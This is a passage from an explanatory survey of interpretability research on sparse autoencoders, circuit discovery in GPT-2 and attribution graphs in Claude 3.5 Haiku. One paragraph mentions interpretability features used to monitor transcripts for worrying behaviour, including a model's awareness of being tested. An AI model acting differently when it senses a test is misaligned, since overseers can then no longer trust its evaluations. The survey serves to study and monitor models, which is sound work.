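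Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages for each of four features, scoring how well each passage fitted the feature's description from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the passages with the strongest activations fitted, while those with weaker activations fitted less well. The bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on text about other landmarks in San Francisco. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that calling it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, because most of the time it is active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already written that very weak activations probably mean little, and that the strongest have the most effect on behaviour.

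These ratings also start from passages on which the feature is active, so they can't measure how often it misses a passage it should respond to. A feature for insults could be inactive on half of all insults and still get a perfect rating. Templeton and colleagues found such misses hard to measure, partly because it is hard to collect an unbiased set of passages about a concept. The Wikipedia sentences were a basic check for one feature.

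### What the reconstruction leaves out

To measure how much the copy x̂ misses, researchers can replace x with it and let the model continue. The model's predictions get worse, and researchers can express how much worse by finding the point in its training when its loss was equally high. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with its autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

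That is a lot to lose from a single layer, although the effect on a typical prediction may be small. Bushnaq and colleagues' own model, which is tiny by comparison, reached a loss of 2.94 with about 12% of its training computation and finished at 2.71. Between those points, the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from 5.3% to 6.7%. Late training uses a lot of computation for small improvements, but those improvements account for much of the difference between a leading model and one trained with less computation. An explanation that leaves them out may therefore miss the abilities that people most want to understand.

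Another common measure makes the same autoencoder look much better. It compares the increase in loss from using the reconstructions with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros, and almost any reconstruction is better than zeros. If the loss is normally 3, rises to 11 with zeros and is 3.2 with reconstructions, the autoencoder has recovered 97.5% of the loss.

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, although much of the residual stream passes unchanged from one layer to the next. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out that these autoencoders use capacity to encode the same information more than once, and that tests on single layers don't predict the damage from replacing several layers at once. They train each later autoencoder only on the part of the activation that an earlier layer can't account for.

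An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another type matched only 3 of the 3,200. Training to reduce reconstruction error favours features that occur often, which is a drawback for anyone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

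### Simpler methods often do better

In 2025, researchers began to compare autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean,

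3 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃),

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0 overall. Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came next. Autoencoders did poorly. They also lost to the difference of two average activations at detecting concepts in text.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench relied on poor descriptions of features. A feature with the wrong description will fail to produce the described concept even if it steers the model well towards something else. They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. In Gemma 2 9B, the selected features steered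 almost as well as LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, but less well than a prompt.

The new method tests only the best matches between features and tags, so it doesn't show that a typical feature steers well. Randomly chosen features with their automated names did about as badly as before. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with a feature a controlled form of damage, and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for commercial products. Their method also needs labelled examples, which a researcher could use to train a probe instead.

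In another comparison, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 datasets to test whether features could help where ordinary probes should do poorly, such as with few examples, wrong labels or unfamiliar kinds of text. Features gave better results on some datasets. But when the researchers let a method choose between features and simpler inputs, having features available did not consistently improve the results.

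Google DeepMind, which had made Gemma Scope, reported similar results in March 2025. Its researchers trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from their training data. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar kinds. The team then made autoencoders a lower research priority.

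These results are not very surprising, because a linear probe is trained on labels for the relevant distinction and can use any direction in the activations, including those missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction. But if the features were the units in which the model stores information, one might expect them to help at least when labels were scarce.

### Features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested autoencoders with the method that had raised doubts about saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 7 billion weights) with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many cases, especially in the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well in fuzzing as those from the trained model. The scores fell to chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

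Token embeddings explain much of this result. Even in an untrained network, the token "bridge" has the same embedding every time, and random layers pass on much of that information. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "bridge" that is easy to name and gets a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly still responded to one or a few. The code error feature would be hard to explain by token embeddings, because it responds to many different mistakes in different languages. But the average score for a million features doesn't show how many are like the code error feature.

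Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. Their autoencoders had 73,728 features and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This version did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It scored slightly higher (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of factual edits, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

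However, a cosine of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A direction can meet that limit and also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the autoencoder needs, even if the needed direction is at right angles to the random start. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with fully frozen parts are a better control, and they mostly did worse. With a frozen decoder, the autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the factual edits. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The frozen decoder did equal the trained one in one setting at detecting concepts with a single feature, probably because some of 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

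Researchers can also train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points and compare the features. Liu did this on a small transformer trained on arithmetic in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but at that point the two sets of features agreed no better than random directions. Agreement kept growing for more than 1,000 passes and ended at an average cosine of 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. Stopping training when the error levels off may therefore leave an autoencoder with features that another run would not produce.

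### Searching for what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that the disappointing comparisons tested autoencoders on the wrong task. If a researcher already knows the concept, a simple probe trained on labelled examples will usually do better, but an autoencoder can supply candidate concepts that nobody thought to label. They had used one to find patterns in collections of text, such as what makes a headline attract readers, and it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings on real data as competing methods. Because that work studied the texts rather than the network that processed them, it supports the general argument more than any claim about how a network works.

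Anthropic uses autoencoders in a similar way to investigate its own models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important features that were active in it. Some of these features reflect a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use such a feature as a probe to monitor other transcripts.

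The search takes a lot of work because an autoencoder analyses each token separately. If 50 features are active on each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) also note in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders often recover only concepts tied to single tokens or short stretches of text. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and training an autoencoder on the averages. This autoencoder describes the entire answer with 50 features.

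In one example, a user asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest features of the ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets of features as complete descriptions of a turn, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. The turn-averaged features were less useful for identifying one turn among ten (74% correct, against 95% for the ordinary features), because the ordinary features often reveal particular words.

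This is evidence that autoencoders can direct people to something worth investigating, but not that they find it more often than someone who reads the transcript, because Der and colleagues compared two kinds of autoencoder only with each other. A feature's description is also only a hypothesis, and a convincing one can easily arise, as happened with the untrained networks. To confirm it, researchers still need new examples and interventions, much as DeGrave and colleagues had to edit X-rays to confirm what their saliency maps suggested.

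### Splitting the weights instead

An autoencoder describes what a network's activations contain, but not how the weights compute them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed splitting the weights into simple parts that add up to the original network, with as few parts as possible needed for any one input. This method required too much computation for realistic models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that required less, and in May 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

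This version writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, so that its effect on an activation x is

Wx ≈ Σ (v_c·x) u_c

Each part c measures how far the activation extends along one direction, v_c, and outputs that amount of another direction, u_c. A separate network learns to predict which parts matter for each token. Training removes the parts predicted not to matter in many combinations, including some chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and penalises any change. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit the same, but removing only one changes it. The method therefore counts both parts as necessary, which a test that only removed them together would miss.

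The result had about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. With the rest removed, the loss matched that of a model trained with 8% to 27% of the computation, depending on the method of removal. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was 10% after replacing only one layer, but the models differ so much in size that the comparison is loose. The parts also cover attention, including computations spread over several heads. The researchers used the parts to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

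The method can still misjudge which parts matter. After a 20-step search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary parts, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where deleting all its weight matrices gives about 67. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search, but this one clearly fails the longer ones. The model they decomposed is also small, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

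## Can the parts that carry out a behaviour be identified?

A circuit is a set of a network's parts, along with the connections between them, that can still produce a behaviour when researchers disable the rest of the network. Identifying a circuit shows which features or neurons work together on a task, which a list of them does not.

Each part of a transformer reads what all the earlier parts have added to the residual stream, so it has a connection, or edge, from each of them. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons, but about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key determine how much weight the head puts on each position, and the value determines what it copies from there.

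### How researchers find a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first choose a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. For example, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 usually continues with a number above 17. The measure is the total probability of such numbers minus that of the others. Researchers then pair each prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information. Here, the corrupted prompt might start the war in 1501, so that almost any ending is possible. They decide whether to study whole heads or smaller parts, and use patching to find the parts that affect the output directly, then the parts that affect those, and so on back to the input. Finally, they test the circuit with everything else disabled.

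Researchers often put patching results on a common scale. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted one has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is 4 for the clean prompt and −4 for the corrupted one. Copying one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference from −4 to 2. The score is

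(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75,

so this head alone restores three quarters of the difference.

The scores of different heads need not add up to 1. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, each may restore most of the difference. The reverse experiment, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, could then miss both heads, because when one is corrupted the other would still produce the answer.

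The score also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.267, while a larger circuit had an error of about 80. A very small denominator could explain such large errors. The paper finds that bad scores on single prompts usually come from how the error measure interacts with the distribution of importance scores across the edges, rather than from the circuit leaving out important edges.

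### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models needs only two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley".

1. At "ley", the first head puts its weight on the token before it and records in the residual stream that this token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", the later head, called an induction head, has a query that matches positions where the previous token was "Durs". It therefore puts its weight on "ley".
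3. The induction head copies "ley", which raises that token's logit.

An induction head works with another attention head to continue A B … A with B, where A and B can be any tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and makes that token more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by running a model on random tokens repeated in the same order. Because the sequence is random, memorised phrases can't explain the head's behaviour.

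Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never improved much on this measure.

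Something else the models learned at that time could have caused both changes. The researchers therefore altered the architecture so that each key could mix information from the current token and the one before it, which makes the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned from context too, and models with more layers did so earlier than before. In small models without neurons, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not have such ablations for their largest models, and they described the evidence there as correlational.

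Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten solved examples of a task and asked it to solve another. Accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples illustrate. They identified these heads by averaging each head's output over normal prompts, inserting the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much more likely the correct answer became.

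Induction heads and function vector heads often behave alike, so a careless ablation can attribute the effect of one kind to the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, models with over a billion weights lost about as little accuracy as when they removed random heads. But on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups use "in-context learning" to mean different things. Many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

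### How GPT-2 finds the right name

The most thoroughly studied circuit in a language model is the one that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in the smallest GPT-2. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. To get the right answer, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

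To disable a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This kept information about grammar but removed information about which name was repeated. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen destination while keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

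| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal where it was |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also signals where the first "John" was |
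| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, collect these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

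The researchers tested these descriptions separately. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also asked what the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") pass on. It could be the name to avoid or the position to avoid. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both pieces of information were different, and found that

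logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T.

P is 1 if the position signal points to the correct name and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself. When both signals point to the other name, the formula predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The induction heads contribute to the position signal here, although they copied a token in the earlier example, so a head's usual function is not enough to tell what it does in a particular circuit.

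When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads made up for the loss. They suggest that these backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop redundant ones.

They then applied three tests to the circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit.

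- Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model. The difference between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.
- Completeness requires the two to stay similar after researchers remove the same heads K from both. The measure is |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, which should be small for every choice of K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets with a score of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
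- Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some situation. After the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads, removing any one head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The 26 heads therefore reproduce the behaviour well but leave out something that can replace them. The faithfulness test alone would not have revealed this. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, which was closer than the larger circuit. Yet it failed the completeness test even for random sets. The account also covers only attention heads. The blocks of neurons stayed active throughout, and disabling all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

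### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full network and goes through the edges from the output back to the input. For each edge, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original. If this distance grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. For the task about the length of a war, it kept 68 of GPT-2's edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

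ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for each edge. Its result also depends on what replaces the removed activations. On two artificial transformers with known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts.

Attribution patching is much faster. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation a on the measure m from the gradient:

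effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every edge. But like a simple saliency map, the method misses effects where the gradient is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between clean and corrupted inputs, as integrated gradients does. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

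*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods on four tasks, including the one about names. Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. Each circuit's faithfulness score has the same form as the patching score. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a network with every part ablated, and 1 if it matches the full model. Two measures summarise the scores over all sizes. CMD is the average distance from 1, so lower is better, and CPR is the average score, so higher is better.

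EAP-IG did best overall. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion weights, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for plain attribution patching and 0.72 for random circuits. Measuring each edge's effect exactly did worse than either patching method, with a CMD of 0.49. The exact method tests edges one at a time, which can miss the effect of removing many together. It was also so slow that the researchers used fewer examples.

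Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had trained to use a known circuit. Methods were scored on how well they ranked the circuit's edges above the others, and guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.71, and a slower version that takes its steps between activations instead of inputs scored 0.81. These methods can find circuits that reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly without reliably identifying the edges responsible.

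A high CPR can also be misleading. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which a combination of four methods raised the CPR for GPT-2 on the name task from 1.85 to 2.43. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out parts that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of the CPR lead of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, came from exceeding 1 in this way. CMD is more suitable for explaining what a model does, because it penalises a circuit for outperforming the full model.

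Another common test is to remove the circuit and check that the rest of the network fails. But *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind single answers, found that the rest performed poorly even when the circuit itself didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well. The test can rule out a circuit that the model doesn't need, but passing it is weak evidence that the circuit is right.

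### Many circuits for one task

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six results with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first part alone gives this output. So do the second and fourth together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits have no parts in common and both match the network on every input. All six parts are active in the full network, so nothing in its behaviour singles out either circuit.

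*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how Méloux and others looked for every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found several error-free circuits in the same network, and several ways to interpret a single circuit.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to language models. They trained an on-off switch for each edge of GPT-2 to find a small set of edges that could do the name task with every other edge set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected for random sets of these sizes. Overlaps on eight other tasks were similar, at 5% to 11%.

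Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many ways small contributions can add up to the required total. Suppose four edges contribute 2, 2, 1 and 1 to a logit difference, and the correct answer needs a total of 3. One edge contributing 2 and one contributing 1 are enough, so the network contains two separate circuits. With 32,000 edges, there are vastly more possible combinations. On this account, the alternative circuits are active all the time, unlike the backup heads, which take over only when others fail.

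This evidence weakens some claims about circuits less than others. The circuits found in 20 searches with the penalty all shared 11 edges. Independent random sets of edges, each as large as these circuits, would almost certainly share none, and the 11 edges alone were more than 90% accurate. They therefore seem to be a common core of some sort, although Chen and colleagues see their small number as evidence against one.

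They reduced it to a circuit of three edges, running from the input to the first block of neurons, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. This circuit was 86.7% accurate. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers. With its query and key disconnected, it should spread its attention evenly over the text and lower the logit of every name it finds. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" would fall further. If this is how the three-edge circuit works, it gets the right answer by counting names, whereas in the intact model the same head lowers the logit of the right answer. The circuit would then be sufficient for the task without explaining how GPT-2 normally does it.

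The number of different circuits also depends on how strict the test is. Accuracy requires only that the circuit give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", by any margin and regardless of other words. Chen and colleagues compared two objectives for another method that trains switches. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when circuits only had to pick the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. The stricter test ruled out some of the alternative circuits, but far from all of them.

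Part of the variation comes from the search itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes variation due to the sample of prompts from variation due to researchers' choices, such as how they corrupt a prompt. Chen and colleagues found both kinds. Changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuits that attribution patching found, and changing the order in which ACDC visited a layer's heads changed the circuits it found. When ACDC used activations from corrupted prompts, its circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

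### Circuits with guarantees

The usual tests use a limited number of prompts or images, and a circuit that matches the network on these may fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit matches. Their first guarantee covers every input within a small distance of a given image. The circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's:

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

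A second guarantee is that the circuit matches the network when the disabled parts are set to any values they could take on a range of inputs, not just to zeros or averages.

To prove the first guarantee, the researchers place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. A verification program calculates bounds on how far the two outputs can differ across the whole region. If the bounds are within δ, the circuit passes. The search otherwise works like ACDC. It removes one part at a time as long as the circuit still passes.

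For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary circuits averaged 16.5 parts, and 46.5% of them met the first guarantee. Circuits found with the verifier averaged 19.2 parts, and all of them met it. On three other image collections, between 9.5% and 27.6% of ordinary circuits met the first guarantee. Across all four collections, between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits met the second.

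The verifier took about 50 minutes per search on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary search took a quarter of a second. The researchers tested only small image networks, and current verifiers cannot handle leading language models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to given inputs, so an equivalent result for the name task would not cover a sentence with a different structure.

Hadad and colleagues also show why "minimal" can mean several things. In the example with six parts, the first three form a circuit that computes x₂, and removing any one of them breaks it. Removing the second and third together leaves a circuit that still works, so a search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at the three-part circuit. Adding a part can also break a circuit in this network, since x₂ alone works but x₂ ⊕ x₁ does not. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, requiring both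 guarantees together ensures that adding parts never breaks a circuit. The one-at-a-time search then always ends with a circuit that would break if any group of parts were removed.

These guarantees make it much safer to say that a circuit matches the network, but they don't show that the network has no other circuit for the task. Suppose that every valid circuit must contain part a and at least one of parts b and c. If {a, b} and {a, c} both work, they are equally small, and a verifier could certify both.

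### What a circuit claim can support

A well-tested circuit is evidence that certain parts of a network are enough to produce a behaviour on a specified kind of input, when everything else is replaced in a specified way. If removing those parts from the full network also damages the behaviour, the network depends on them. Neither result shows that the circuit is the only mechanism, or that it works the same way on other inputs.

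Such a claim can still lead to new predictions. Because the GPT-2 circuit relies on finding the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors when both names are repeated. They split the prompt into two sentences and put a third between them, such as "Mary had a good day", so that "Mary" also occurred twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on these prompts.

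Circuits with different edges may also have more in common at another level of description. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits for English and Spanish were very similar, and both relied on a direction that represents whether the subject is singular or plural. A claim about that direction could still be true if researchers found several sets of edges that carry the information.

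The hardest claim to support is that a network can no longer do something. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability would need to find all the parts that can produce it, including those that stay inactive until others fail. In GPT-2, for example, disabling the three attention heads that seemed to produce the answer reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%.

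## Can the steps behind a single answer be traced in a production model?

The circuits in GPT-2 describe how a small model handles one type of sentence. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way to trace how a much larger model reaches a particular answer. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others on the way to the next token. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

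### How to build an attribution graph

The features of a sparse autoencoder are hard to connect from one layer to the next because the neurons in between apply a nonlinearity, which makes the effect of one feature depend on which others are present. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing a block of neurons. It takes the block's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned features.

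Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. With x(l) as the residual stream at layer l, the features' activations and the predicted output of the neurons are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ and the neurons' real output while penalising active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

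Replacing all the neurons with these features gives a rather inaccurate copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time on prompts that left out easy predictions. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They add the missing part of each layer's output as an error term, and freeze the attention weights and layer normalisation at the values the original model computed. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

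Everything between one feature and the next is now multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (fixed weight from s to t).

The influences on a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, if a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and −1 from an error term, its value is 4.

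Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. Software removes the features that contribute least to the output, whether directly or through other features. This typically leaves a tenth as many features and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of features may remain. The researchers group those with similar roles by hand, then test the resulting explanation by changing the features in the original model.

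### From Dallas to Austin

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes names of capitals. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

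They then suppressed each group in Claude by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

To swap Texas for California, the researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the California ones, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

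### Choosing a rhyme in advance

When Claude followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected Claude to write the line without a plan and choose a rhyme only at the last word, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

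When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at any other token did not affect the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they turned on features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

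The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or Claude may not always plan. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in later work on rhymes. The model must represent the planned word before producing it, and this representation must affect what the model produces. The "rabbit" case meets both conditions, and researchers have since repeated the finding with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text.

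### Adding 36 and 59

Claude uses two parallel paths for this sum. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

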